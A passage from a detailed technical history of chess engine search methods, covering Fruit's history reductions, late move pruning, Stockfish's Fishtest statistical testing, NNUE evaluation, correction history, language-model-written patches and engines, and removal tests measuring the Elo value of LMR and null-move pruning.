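Hyatt tested the idea by varying Fruit's threshold from 0 to 100%. In the 2007 thread *Fruit and History Reductions*, he reported that a threshold of 0, which turns the reductions off, made Fruit weaker, but he found no pattern among the other settings. Fruit and Crafty also played just as well when he removed the history condition and kept the other rules. He wrote that history counters were little more than "a good source of random numbers" at the depths programs then reached.

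Uri Blass, another programmer, disagreed, suggesting that the best threshold might be only slightly better than its neighbours, and that counters might work if the engine cleared them more often or counted differently. Hyatt had not kept all the data, so he could not show Blass the detailed results. Hyatt had played at least 20 matches of 7,500 games, each with a margin of error of about 6 Elo either way. Comparing two such matches could easily miss a gain of 5 Elo, so his tests rule out a large benefit from Fruit's counters but not a small one.

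Schröder said that his engine played considerably worse without history reductions, but he seems to have meant switching off the reductions, whereas Hyatt was talking about removing the history condition and still reducing moves. Diepeveen also switched off the whole method when he tested Fruit, so his test does not show whether the history counters help.

The two sides agreed about noise more than they seemed to. Schröder noticed in the 1990s that results from deep in the tree quickly contaminated the history table. In *LMR in REBEL*, his notes from 2015, he describes updating the table only during the first eight plies. He also used the scores differently from Fruit, reducing every eligible late move by one ply and increasing the reduction to two or three plies if the move's history score was poor. Reducing the moves with the worst scores by four plies did not work.

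Joona Kiiski, another of Stockfish's original authors, had asked about this use of history scores in the 2009 thread *About LMR & History reductions*. At the time, Hyatt knew of nobody who had tried it.

Programmers kept using the counters. *History Gravity Formula*, a discussion thread, describes an update rule that shrinks a counter's old value whenever it adds a new result, which keeps the number within bounds and gives recent results more weight. According to the anonymous *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development*, Stockfish orders quiet moves with several kinds of history, including tables that take the preceding moves into account. Hyatt was probably right about the crude counters of 2007, but wrong if he meant that no such statistics could help.

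### Late move pruning

Late move pruning skips late quiet moves entirely. Like LMR, it relies on good move ordering, but without a shallow search, the engine can't detect when it has skipped a good move. Programmers therefore use it mainly near the leaves.

The Stockfish code from the 2017 thread contains a separate table of limits for this. If the side to move has not improved its static score, the limit is 3 moves with one ply left, 4 with two and 7 with three. If it has, the limits are 6, 9 and 14. With ten plies left, even the lower limit is 46 moves, more than most positions contain.

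The names of late move pruning and late move reductions (LMR) are easy to confuse. In the forum thread *Pruning*, Kiiski called late move pruning "move count based pruning" and gave "history pruning" as another name for it, although many programmers had used "history pruning" to mean LMR. Toga also discarded moves with very low history scores instead of reducing them. Dart tried the same in Arasan but never got it to work satisfactorily.

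Late move pruning seems to have brought much smaller gains than LMR. In Rebel's *September 2015* (2015), Schröder reported that skipping late moves in the last two plies made his engine about 10% faster. The new version scored 50.8% over 12,000 games, a gain of 5 or 6 Elo, with a margin of error nearly as large.

### How much LMR contributed to Fruit

When programmers discussed Fruit's success, Corbit thought the engine was strong mostly because its code was solid and free of bugs. He also thought its reductions gave it a better branching factor than its rivals, and added that it contained many small improvements whose importance nobody could rank accurately. Another participant, MikeB, called LMR a game changer and said that adding it would strengthen any program that lacked it.

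Fruit's code fits Corbit's account fairly well. Its search used few new techniques. It had null-move pruning with R = 3, a transposition table and one-ply reductions. Futility pruning was available but off by default.

Diepeveen's figure of 1.5 extra plies for Fruit allows a rough estimate of LMR's share. If Fruit's branching factor without LMR was about 2.5, like that of Shredder 6, it would have needed about four times as long to reach the same depth. At the rate Pohl measured for Torch, quadrupling the search time adds about 100 Elo. Dailey also put the value of LMR in his own program at 100 Elo in fast games. But Pohl's rate is only a rough guide, and the calculation ignores whatever Fruit lost by searching late moves less deeply. Hyatt confirmed by testing that Fruit was weaker without reductions, but he did not say by how much.

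A gain of 100 Elo would be a substantial part of Fruit's strength, but it would not explain why Fruit was stronger than other engines that reduced late moves, such as Pepito. The two explanations also overlap, because code quality affects how well LMR works. Schröder observed that better move ordering makes reductions safer. An engine with a bug in its move ordering would reduce good moves more often and waste time searching them again, so the same few lines of LMR code could add much more strength to Fruit than to a less carefully written program.

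## Stockfish: thousands of tested patches and one change of evaluation

Stockfish had null-move pruning and late move reductions from its early years, so its developers had to look elsewhere for further gains. Since 2013 they have found most of those gains in changes so small that few programmers could have measured them before. Together, the gains are large. *PAWN* (2026), a study of piece values, gives the original Stockfish an estimated rating of 2747 and Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692. With that difference, the original would score less than half a point on average in a 100-game match. The gap is approximate because the two ratings come from different sources.

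In August 2020 the developers added a neural network to evaluate positions, and Stockfish gained about 90 Elo at once, much more than from any other change.

### How Fishtest accepts a patch

Marco Costalba announced Fishtest, the volunteer testing network, on 1 May 2013, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. A patch (a proposed change to the code) meant to make Stockfish stronger has to pass a self-play test in fast games and then another in slower ones.

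Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, so the number of games isn't fixed in advance. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that a patch gains 0.25 Elo and that it gains 1.25. As results come in, it calculates how much more likely they are under the second hypothesis than under the first. It accepts the patch if this ratio reaches 19 to 1, rejects it if the ratio falls to 1 to 19, and otherwise continues. If either hypothesis is exactly right, the chance of a wrong decision is about 5%. Fishtest reports the natural logarithm of the ratio, so the limits appear as 2.94 and −2.94.

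The engines play each opening twice, with colours reversed. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the test treats each pair of games as a single result with five possible scores, from two losses to two wins. This greatly reduces the number of games the test needs. If an opening strongly favours White, each engine will often win once, and counting the two games separately would treat the opening's effect as random variation.

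When the difference in strength is small, the logarithm is approximately

n (s₁ − s₀)(2s − s₀ − s₁) / (2σ²).

Here n is the number of game pairs, s is the patched engine's average score per game, and s₀ and s₁ are the scores that the two hypotheses predict. Fishtest estimates σ, the standard deviation of a pair's average score, from the results.

### One patch to null-move pruning

Next Chess Move's *Adjust null move pruning constants* gives the full results for one accepted patch. The patch changed the formula that sets the depth of a null-move search to divide by 256 instead of 213. 256 is a power of two, which computers can divide by slightly faster. The author adjusted the formula's other constants so that its results would not change at depths below about 133.

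| Test | Hypotheses, in Elo | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −0.25 and 1.25 | 57,048 | 6,616 | 6,392 | 77% | 1.4 Elo |
| Slower | 0.25 and 1.25 | 45,960 | 2,419 | 2,229 | 90% | 1.4 Elo |

In the slower test, n = 22,980, s = 0.50207, s₀ = 0.50036, s₁ = 0.50180 and σ = 0.1053. The formula gives 2.95, just past the limit, so the test stopped and the patch passed.

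The true gain is probably smaller than 1.4 Elo. The slower test has a margin of error of about 1 Elo either way, and a test that stops as soon as the results look good enough tends to overestimate the gain. This patch hardly changes the search, so any real gain has to come from speed. In February 2026, a compiler setting made Stockfish 3% faster, and the test results in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) work out to a gain of 3.4 Elo. At that rate, a gain of 1.4 Elo would take a speedup of more than 1%, which is a lot to expect from one division.

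Still, few useless patches get through both tests. The standard formulas for sequential tests give these chances of passing, assuming that a patch gains the same amount at both speeds:

| True gain | Fast test | Slower test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Elo | 12% | 1% | 0.15% |
| 0.5 Elo | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 1 Elo | 88% | 81% | 71% |
| 1.5 Elo | 98% | 99% | 97% |

A patch with no effect has about one chance in 700 of passing both tests. Because the tests are so strict, Fishtest also rejects nine out of ten patches worth half an Elo point.

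Patches that do change the search can take even more games to test. In January 2025 Stockfish's developers increased the margin for futility pruning in positions where the static score seemed unreliable. This patch needed 545,504 fast games to pass, and the counts in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346* (2025) imply a gain of 0.7 Elo.

The developers use looser test limits for simplifications, which only have to show that they do little or no harm. A change with no effect passes such a test about 90% of the time. In May 2026 they reverted a patch partly because it had passed only a simplification test, although it changed the code enough to need the stricter test. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) adds that the code differed between the two tests cited for the commit.

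### NNUE, a neural network inside alpha-beta

In 2020 Stockfish adopted a new evaluation function, an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi in 2018. The engine encodes the position as a long list of ones and zeros, in which each entry stands for one combination of a king's square with another piece and its square. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a network of four layers that reduces this list to a single score. The first step takes the most arithmetic, but a typical move changes only a few entries. Since alpha-beta makes and takes back one move at a time, the engine can keep the sums from that step and adjust them for the entries that changed. The search uses the network's score as it used the old one, to stand pat, make pruning decisions and compare moves.

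The developers trained the network to predict the scores that Stockfish returned after searching millions of positions to moderate depth. A static score from the network therefore includes some of what a search would find. The network was slower than the old evaluation function, and Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish examined about half as many positions per second with it.

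The better scores more than made up for the lost speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 92.8 Elo over 60,000 fast games on one processor thread, and of 89.5 Elo over 40,000 games with twice the time and eight threads. Both margins of error are about 2 Elo. By comparison, Stockfish 11, the last release before NNUE, was 50 Elo stronger than Stockfish 10.

Shortly before Stockfish 12 was released, *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?* (Steppenwolf, Deberger and Uski) discussed a test in which the new version was 130 Elo ahead of Stockfish 11 after 49,862 games and had won 15 game pairs for every one it lost. The Stockfish team called this a "jump in strength" and credited it to NNUE and to tuning the rest of the engine around it. An archived wiki page, *Stockfish NNUE*, describes one such adjustment from August 2020, which gained about 20 Elo by going back to the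 faster handcrafted evaluation in positions where material was clearly unbalanced.

### What later releases gained

The developers have published these figures for Stockfish 16, Stockfish 17, Stockfish 17.1, Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19:

| Release | Compared with | Gain, up to | Game pairs won for each one lost | Search changes in the notes | Evaluation changes in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
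| 16 | 15 | 50 Elo | Up to 12 | General improvements, especially for long analyses | Larger, more accurate network |
| 17 | 16 | 46 Elo | Up to 4.5 | None | None |
| 17.1 | 17 | 20 Elo | Nearly 2 | None | None |
| 18 | 17 | 46 Elo | 4 | Correction history | Threat inputs |
| 19 | 18 | 44 Elo | More than 3 | None | Pawn-pair inputs, better training |

Stockfish 18 came out in January 2026, and Stockfish 19, the newest release, came out in September 2026. The Elo gain given for Stockfish 18 already includes the gain from 17.1, so Stockfish improved by at most about 136 Elo from version 16 to version 19, assuming that gains measured in separate tests add up.

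Threat inputs give the network information about which pieces attack or defend which others. They slow the evaluation, so their value depends on the processor. *Stockfish TI is coming* (Laight, Hai and Modern Times, November 2025) discusses a developer's estimate that they gain about 15 Elo on ARM processors, the kind in most phones, but nothing so far on the x86 processors in most desktop computers.

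The training data has changed too. The first networks learned from Stockfish's own searches. For Stockfish 18, the developers trained on more than 100 billion positions with scores from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that uses a much larger neural network and a different kind of search. For Stockfish 19, they used hundreds of billions. They also removed a second, smaller network that Stockfish had used in some positions.

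The release notes do not divide the gains between search and evaluation, and search may have changed even where the notes list no search changes. *Stockfish 18* (counterdepth, 2026) gives an example of a small search change in a rough summary of research by the contributor Daniel Monroe. In Stockfish 17, when the best move so far was a capture, the engine reduced the depth for all the other moves by exactly one ply. Stockfish 18 reduces it by 1119/1024 of a ply, or about 1.09.

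### Correction history

Correction history, the most prominent search change in these notes, adjusts the evaluation. It records, for each pawn structure, how far search results have differed from static scores. If searches have repeatedly returned scores below the static ones for a pawn structure, the engine lowers the static score the next time that structure appears.

In the example engine from the discussion of futility pruning, with three plies left and beta at 51, a static score of 380 centipawns was enough for a cutoff because 380 − 300 = 80. If correction history lowers the score by 32, the margin leaves 348 − 300 = 48, which is below beta, so the engine has to search the position.

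According to Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history*, the first version of correction history gave more weight to deeper searches. It ignored results where the best move was a capture, since a capture can change the score for reasons that have little to do with the pawns. It also limited the correction to 32 of Stockfish's internal scoring units.

The idea came from another engine, Caissa. Michael Chaly, who wrote the Stockfish version, also looked at the code of a third engine, Seer, but he says the version that finally passed was nothing like Seer's in its details (Chaly, 2024, *@Discord guys*).

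Other patches extended the method. In September 2024 the developers added a second table, indexed by the number of pieces of each type on the board. The fast test reported in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240909-1543* (2024) took 189,472 games and implies a gain of 1 Elo. Eight days later they added three more tables, an idea from the engine Sirius. By January 2025 they had found the one for major pieces unnecessary, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250126-2141* (2025) records its removal.

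In December 2025, Stockfish's developers let processor threads share their correction tables, so that each thread could use what the others had found. Rucsandescu and Uski (2025), in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, report a gain of up to 11 Elo, which is large for a recent patch. Sharing helps only when Stockfish runs on several threads. On very large machines, sharing one table among all the processors slowed the engine by 40% in the patch author's test. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025) explains that Stockfish therefore keeps a separate table for each group of processor cores that has its own memory, which reduced the slowdown to 6%.

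### Automated tuning and patches by language models

In 2010, David-Tabibi and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find settings for the engine Falcon that played about as well as the hand-tuned ones. The algorithm didn't play any games. It tested about 500 versions of Falcon on 879 tactical problems and counted the positions each version searched before it found the right move, up to 500,000 per problem. The best version then beat Crafty by 178.5 to 121.5. The hand-tuned Falcon beat Crafty by 173.5 to 126.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

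Fishtest tunes Stockfish's settings by shifting many of them slightly at random, playing that version against one with the opposite shifts, and moving the settings towards the winner's. In February 2026 the developers adopted values that gained 3 to 4 Elo in very long games. They had also run a test to confirm that these values made Stockfish weaker in fast games, and the counts in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026) imply a loss of nearly 6 Elo.

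Tuning can only find better numbers for methods the engine already has, whereas a language model can propose new code. *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?* (Matovic, Triller and syzygy, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Jost Triller had a language model write patches for Stockfish. Triller's scripts ran preliminary tests, and Triller submitted the successful patches to Fishtest by hand. By July 2025, three of roughly 500 candidates had passed the fast test and none the slower one.

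In August one of the patches passed the slower test too, with 82,891 wins and 81,995 losses in 321,012 games, a gain of about 1 Elo. A patch with no effect would pass that test about 1% of the time. Triller had already tried several others, so luck is possible, though unlikely. Srdja Matovic remarked that three in 500 sounded like trial and error. Triller agreed and replied that humans work the same way, with a better success rate.

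There seems to be no published account of another such patch since, but a contributor could use a language model without saying so, and Fishtest would treat the patch like any other. Most of the reports from 2026 are about models writing whole engines, which they have quickly become better at. Matovic's *YATT* collects earlier attempts, beginning with a 2022 program by GPT-3 that played random legal moves. GPT-4o's engine from 2024 contained a routine for null-move pruning, but its search never called it. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, June 2026) presents an engine rated about 3200 that Anthropic's Claude wrote in about a week under Hogarth's direction. Hogarth trained its NNUE network from scratch on a home computer.

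That is far beyond any human player, but reaching it mostly takes known methods, which a model can learn from published code. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) studied chess engines written by coding agents and found the rarer refinements of quiescence search mainly where someone had prompted the agent to raise the engine's Elo. The engines differed more in their evaluation than in their search.

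*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a harder task, to find algorithms that work across many games. In chess, the algorithms they found scored 0% against a Stockfish limited to a middling skill level and 20,000 positions per move. Because the algorithms were meant to be general, this is weak evidence about what a model could add to Stockfish. Triller's patch is still the most direct test, but the model that wrote it was much weaker than those of late 2026.

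### Why the steps are so small

Draws partly explain why the measured gain is so small. In the slower test of the null-move patch, 90% of the games were drawn. The patched engine won 52% of the rest, which would imply a gain of 14 Elo instead of 1.4 if the draws did not count.

Draws can also make a whole release look insignificant. SCCT (2026), a hobbyist's rating list from February 2026, put Stockfish 18 at 3803 and Stockfish 17 at 3800, each with a margin of error of 5 points. The developers' own tests showed a difference of up to 46 points. The list's top engines drew 73% of their games, and most of their opponents were other versions of Stockfish.

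But unbalanced openings can keep draws down. The superfinal of the Top Chess Engine Championship had 64 draws in 100 games in 2023 and 36 in 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Fishtest's draw rate has also fallen, to 49% in the slower test of Triller's patch. That patch still gained only 1 Elo, and other recent search patches gain about as much in fast tests with similar draw rates. So draws shrink the measured gains, but they can't be the main reason individual patches add so little.

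Better measurement explains why so many small steps appear in the record. A developer in the 1990s who played 100 games could not distinguish a gain of 5 Elo from a loss of 5, and would have kept or discarded such changes more or less at random. In *sprt and margin of error*, a discussion with Ajedrecista, Stockfish co-author Gary Linscott explained that Fishtest's settings suit small improvements, and that anyone who expected gains of 60 or 70 Elo would choose different settings.

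However, Fishtest would have detected larger gains. At the same draw rate, a patch worth 10 Elo would have passed the slower null-move test after about 3,400 games instead of 45,960. If developers were still finding search methods worth 50 Elo, Fishtest would detect them within hours.

The remaining possibility, that the ideas are running out, seems largely right for search alone. The main methods are decades old, and most recent search patches adjust them or combine them with new statistics. A change can add far more strength to an engine that doesn't already have something similar. For example, a developer writing on Lichess gained 80 Elo by giving a network separate weights for different king positions. Stockfish's first network already had a more detailed version of this.

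The engine as a whole, however, shows no obvious decline in gains per release. The Stockfish team measured gains of about 50 Elo for Stockfish 6 and 60 for Stockfish 7, not much more than for the releases of 2026, although the test conditions and the time between releases varied. In December 2025 Stefan Pohl feared that progress would soon stall again. Silvian Rucsandescu replied that there were still enough ways to improve the engine, such as giving the network more information about controlled squares and king safety. Stockfish 19 then gained up to 44 Elo in about seven months, largely through a better network, judging by its release notes.

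Fishtest may also favour small steps. A patch has to make the current engine stronger immediately, so a new design that needs months of work to overtake the old one would fail every test until then. NNUE avoided this problem because shogi programmers had already developed it, and volunteers adapted it to chess in a separate version of Stockfish. By the time it reached Fishtest, it was far stronger than the existing engine.

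## What each technique is worth, and why the answer varies

Fishtest measures how much a change adds to Stockfish at the time of the test, when the engine already contains dozens of other methods. The same change might have added far more ten years earlier. Developers use removal tests to value methods that an engine already has, and the results vary widely, even for the same method.

### Four versions of Crafty

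The most informative removal test dates from July 2010, when Hyatt, in *value of LMR and null-move*, compared four versions of Crafty 23.3. Each played 30,000 games against the same set of opponents from the same starting positions, and Hyatt ran everything twice:

| Null-move pruning | LMR | Rating, first run | Rating, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 2457 | 2457 |
| On | Off | 2587 | 2586 |
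| Off | On | 2643 | 2641 |
| On | On | 2704 | 2703 |

Each rating has a margin of error of 3 or 4 points. Null-move pruning alone made Crafty 130 Elo stronger, and LMR alone made it 185 stronger. Together they added only about 247, because each method was worth less in an engine that already had the other:

| Order of adding the methods | Null-move pruning adds | LMR adds |
|---|---|---|
| Null-move pruning, then LMR | 130 | 117 |
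| LMR, then null-move pruning | 62 | 185 |

Most programmers adopted null-move pruning years before LMR. In that order, these figures make the two methods look about equally valuable. If programmers had discovered LMR first, it would have looked three times as valuable as null-move pruning, even with the same code. The gain from each technique therefore depends partly on the order of discovery.

A removal test measures how much a method adds when all the others are already in place. Switching off null-move pruning lowers the complete engine's rating by 62 Elo, and switching off LMR lowers it by 117, for a sum of 179. Switching off both lowers it by 247, which is 68 more. Either method can supply those 68 points, so the engine loses them only when both are off.

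Pettersson expected little overlap because LMR and null-move pruning save work in different positions. But with both methods, the engine uses the saved time to search deeper, and an extra ply probably adds less strength to a search that is already deep.

The table doesn't show what null-move pruning was worth in the 1990s, since Hyatt tested the code and hardware of 2010. He recalled that it gained only about 50 Elo in an earlier large match. The value of LMR had changed too. Hyatt had measured it at 80 Elo a year earlier, and had since made Crafty reduce moves more aggressively, by two plies almost everywhere.

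Hyatt also tested Crafty's previous releases. Version 23.0 scored 2543, so Crafty had gained about 160 Elo in three releases, though neither method was new to it. Version 23.3 was stronger than 23.0 even with LMR switched off.

### Late move reductions in other engines

Hyatt next switched off LMR in Stockfish 1.8, expecting a similar loss, but the engine was only 44 Elo weaker without it. Each version played about 20,500 games against the other and four older engines, with one minute per player plus one second per move. An early match between the two versions had shown a difference of 50 Elo.

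In the same thread, Stanisavljevic said that Hyatt had missed one of the places where Stockfish reduced moves. Hyatt replied that he had disabled all of them, and later posted his three changes.

Tom King, another programmer, asked Schröder and Hyatt why LMR was worth nearly 200 Elo in Crafty but only about 65 in Stockfish in slower games. The difference is smaller than these figures suggest, because the Crafty figure was measured without null-move pruning, while Hyatt tested Stockfish with it. With null-move pruning, LMR was worth 117 Elo in Crafty, still about twice as much as in Stockfish. The participants suggested several reasons for the remaining difference.

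The most convincing explanation came from a participant called BB+, who pointed out that Stockfish's other pruning left fewer moves for LMR to reduce. With five plies left to search, Stockfish 1.8 skipped nearly all moves after about the tenth, unless they seemed to make a threat. It also skipped earlier moves if the static score was too far below alpha. Without LMR, the engine still avoided searching most of those moves. ProbCut had shown the same pattern in Crafty, where it gained about 90 Elo without null-move pruning and nothing with it.

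Hyatt wondered whether one of Stockfish's extensions was responsible. King suggested that Crafty might have a better version of LMR, or one that suited its evaluation function unusually well. Nobody tested these ideas separately.

Another participant objected that an engine without LMR has a higher branching factor, so Hyatt should have retuned its time management. That is a fair criticism of removal tests, but the lack of retuning can't explain the small loss, because retuning would have made the version without LMR stronger and the measured value of LMR even lower.

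Jost Triller raised the same problem about his own engine, Nalwald, in a 2021 discussion. He had tuned the rest of the engine around LMR, so removing it also removed the benefit of that tuning. Dean, Litov and Triller (2021), in *Elo expected from LMR*, give results for three engines, and King's test of his own much weaker program adds a fourth:

| Engine | Test | Value of LMR |
|---|---|---|
| Nalwald | Removed, 1,000 games | 160 Elo |
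| Drofa | Added, 600 games | 91 Elo |
| King's engine | Removed, 320 games per version | 55 Elo |
| Blunder | Added, very fast games | 32 Elo |

The margin of error is about 40 Elo for King's figure and about 20 for Nalwald's and Drofa's. Even so, LMR was clearly worth more in Nalwald than in Blunder. Christian Dean, who wrote Blunder, found that LMR did not help until he added the history heuristic, and the developer of another engine found the same.

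Joost Buijs, another programmer, found that a better evaluation function also allows more aggressive reductions. Schröder's engine ProDeo shows how closely an engine's parts can depend on each other. It has ordered quiet moves by fixed values for each piece and square since the 1980s, when Schröder had no memory to spare for a history table. He tried several times to switch to history tables, as used in other engines, without success. He suspected that the rest of the move ordering had become too dependent on the old values.

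### Stockfish's changing estimates

Stockfish's developers have tested many of its search methods by removing them. In April 2018 Joost VandeVondele switched off one feature at a time and ran 60,000 fast games for each, enough for a margin of error of about 1.8 Elo. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018), singular extensions, which search a move more deeply when it is much better than all the alternatives, were worth 60 Elo, and razoring was worth 2. In Delorme's much simpler engine Dumb, razoring was worth 50 Elo.

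VandeVondele hoped the figures would show developers which features to improve and which to simplify, and advised against repeating the tests more than once a year. The next set of results, with 20,000 games per feature and an error margin of 3 Elo, appeared in January 2020. The measured value of reverse futility pruning had risen from about 30 Elo to about 50. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020), the code for this technique had not changed except for its pruning margins. VandeVondele attributed the increase to changes elsewhere in the search.

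After Stockfish adopted its neural network, another contributor repeated the tests with 20,000 games per feature and balanced openings, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20211221-1247* (2021) records. Comments in the engine's code then gave the values in the last column:

| Method | 2018 | January 2020 | After December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse futility pruning | 30 | 50 | 25 |
| All rules for skipping moves near the leaves | 170 | 200 | 98 |
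| Singular extensions | 60 | | 58 |
| Late move reductions | | | 98 |
| Null-move pruning | | | 22 |
| ProbCut | | | 4 |

When added last, null-move pruning was worth only about a third as much in Stockfish as in Crafty. A likely reason is that Stockfish tries reverse futility pruning first, which removes many of the positions where a null-move search would produce a cutoff.

Some of the fall between 2020 and 2021 probably comes from draws, which became more common as Stockfish got stronger. But singular extensions kept almost the same value, so draws are unlikely to explain why the two kinds of pruning lost half of theirs. Another possible cause is the neural network, which arrived in August 2020. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200808-0635* (2020) records a patch author's view that the search was now far from its best settings, especially the parts that used the static score.

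The choice of openings affects measured Elo differences as much as many of these methods do. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, compares Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14 in games of one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. The newer version was 72 Elo stronger with balanced openings and 164 Elo stronger with openings that favoured one side.

In March 2023 a developer used unbalanced openings to estimate the value of additional features. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230325-0820* (2023) describes adding these figures to the code, alongside estimates from balanced openings. A feature could look more valuable than another just because its test produced fewer draws.

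The developers deleted all the estimates in January 2025 because they considered them completely outdated and potentially misleading (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20250125-1929*, 2025). Even the oldest methods have kept changing. In July 2026 the developers made the null-move reduction depend more closely on how far the static score exceeds beta. The results in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026) imply a gain of about 1.6 Elo over 85,504 fast games. A test that removed null-move pruning today would measure that gain together with all the earlier ones.

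### Three techniques in chess and shogi

Branching factors and position counts avoid the problem of draws, though they don't measure playing strength. *Efficiency of three forward-pruning techniques in shogi* (Hoki and Muramatsu, 2012) studies futility pruning, null-move pruning and LMR. *数値最適化手法のコンピュータ将棋への応用* (Hoki, 2012), a lecture on numerical optimisation in computer shogi, presents the shogi results alongside results for chess.

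The chess engine was Crafty and the shogi engine was Bonanza. Hoki estimated the branching factors from 2,014 chess openings and 101 shogi endgames, choosing positions with many possible moves:

| Methods switched on | Branching factor, chess | Branching factor, shogi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Futility pruning | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Null-move pruning | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| LMR | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| All three | 2.1 | 2.8 |

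LMR made the largest difference in both games, as it did in Hyatt's ratings. The three methods also save less work together than their separate results suggest. If each reduced the branching factor by the same proportion regardless of the others, together they would bring it down to 1.4 in chess and 1.8 in shogi. Because their savings overlap, diminishing returns from depth can't be the whole reason Elo gains don't add up.

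Hoki then gave the engines problems in which they had to find the right move, 2,180 in chess and 7,607 in shogi. Crafty searched ten plies and Bonanza six:

| Methods switched on | Positions searched, chess | Solved, chess | Positions searched, shogi | Solved, shogi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162.1 million | 81.3% | 84.9 million | 43.8% |
| Futility pruning | 33.1 million | 78.0% | 4.8 million | 43.3% |
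| Null-move pruning | 5.1 million | 80.1% | 14.8 million | 43.6% |
| LMR | 2.4 million | 73.9% | 5.8 million | 41.7% |
| All three | 0.5 million | 70.5% | 0.5 million | 42.2% |

(Hoki gives exactly 507,000 positions for all three methods in both games, so one of those figures may be a copying error.)

In chess, null-move pruning saved 97% of the work and lost little accuracy. Late move reductions saved slightly more, but the share of problems solved was 7.4 percentage points lower. The pruned searches would do better in a real game, where the engine could use the saved time to search deeper.

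In shogi, the three methods together lowered the rate of correct moves by only 1.6 points. Hoki concluded that pruning methods from chess are even more powerful in shogi, which has more legal moves to prune. However, the chess and shogi problem sets were different, and Bonanza found the right move less than half the time even without pruning. Many of its errors may have had causes that a wider search would not fix.

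In the shogi results, futility pruning left only a third as many positions to search at six plies as null-move pruning did, even though it reduced the branching factor less. Futility pruning mainly removes work near the leaves, which makes the tree much smaller at any depth but does less to slow its growth as depth increases. Null-move pruning should therefore save more in a deep enough search.

### Longer games

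Marco Costalba and Ed Schröder thought that Hyatt's Stockfish games were too short to show the full value of LMR, which they expected to increase in deeper searches. Schröder ran 100 games with five minutes per player and four processor cores per engine, which he considered roughly equivalent to 15-minute games on one core. Stockfish with LMR won 37, drew 56 and lost 7, an advantage of about 108 Elo, with an error range of about 65 to 154.

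Hyatt then repeated his test with ten times the original thinking time. After nearly 2,800 games per version, LMR was worth 60 Elo instead of 44. The margin of error on that increase is about as large as the increase, so the difference could be due to chance. Schröder's higher figure comes from self-play and from far fewer games.

Hyatt had earlier tested LMR in Crafty with games of 10 seconds, one minute and five minutes per player, plus a small increment per move, and found no significant difference.

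Milos Stanisavljevic got a very different result with another engine, Ippolit. He removed both null-move pruning and LMR, left futility pruning on, and played the reduced version against the complete one:

| Time per player | Added per move | Games | Loss without both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 2,000 | 130 Elo |
| 15 seconds | 0.25 seconds | 2,000 | 146 Elo |
| 1 minute | 1 second | 2,000 | 200 Elo |
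| 4 minutes | 4 seconds | 500 | 242 Elo |

He gave a margin of error of 10 Elo for the 2,000-game matches. The margin would be about twice as large for the longest games. Thinking time increased 40-fold from the fastest games to the slowest, and the loss grew by 112 Elo, or about 21 Elo for each doubling of thinking time.

Hyatt and Schröder were discussing LMR alone, and Hyatt at first thought the Ippolit figures also measured only LMR. He also objected that self-play exaggerates differences. Stanisavljevic agreed, but thought self-play nearly always gets the direction of a change right. The exaggeration could make all four figures too high, but it would explain their steady rise only if it grew with thinking time, and nobody in the thread gave a reason why it should.

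The results from Crafty and Ippolit may not conflict. Hyatt and Stanisavljevic eventually established that Hyatt had removed only LMR from Crafty, while Stanisavljevic had removed both LMR and null-move pruning from Ippolit. Null-move pruning might account for most of the increase, since it saved much more work at eight plies than at five in Marsland and Björnsson's Chinese chess program. Stanisavljevic planned to test LMR separately in Ippolit, which would have helped settle the question.

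In 2020, VandeVondele looked at how thinking time affected the value of two of Stockfish's methods. Contrary to VandeVondele's expectations, the value of reverse futility pruning depended strongly on thinking time, while the value of singular extensions did not.

### Why gains can grow with computing power

If a search has an effective branching factor B and examines N positions, it reaches a depth of

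d = ln N / ln B

plies, because N = B^d. A method that reduces B multiplies the depth by the same factor on any computer, so it adds more plies on a faster one.

Suppose a method reduces B from 3 to 2. To reach the new depth without it, the engine would have to examine 3^d positions. Since d = ln N / ln 2, that number equals N^(ln 3 / ln 2), or N^1.585. The method is therefore equivalent to making the computer N^0.585 times faster:

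| Positions searched | Depth with B = 3 | Depth with B = 2 | Equivalent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12.6 plies | 19.9 plies | 3,200 times |
| 100 million | 16.8 plies | 26.6 plies | 48,000 times |

By contrast, a method that makes the tree 20% smaller at every depth helps as much as a computer 1.25 times as fast, however many positions the engine searches.

The versions of Stockfish fit the pattern in the formula. *Useful data* gives the number of positions that each version searched from the starting position. Stockfish 14 needed 6 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 30, 24 times as many to reach depth 40, and 62 times as many to reach depth 49. Stockfish 10 needed 338 times as many as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49, although their effective branching factors were only 1.68 and 1.49 respectively.

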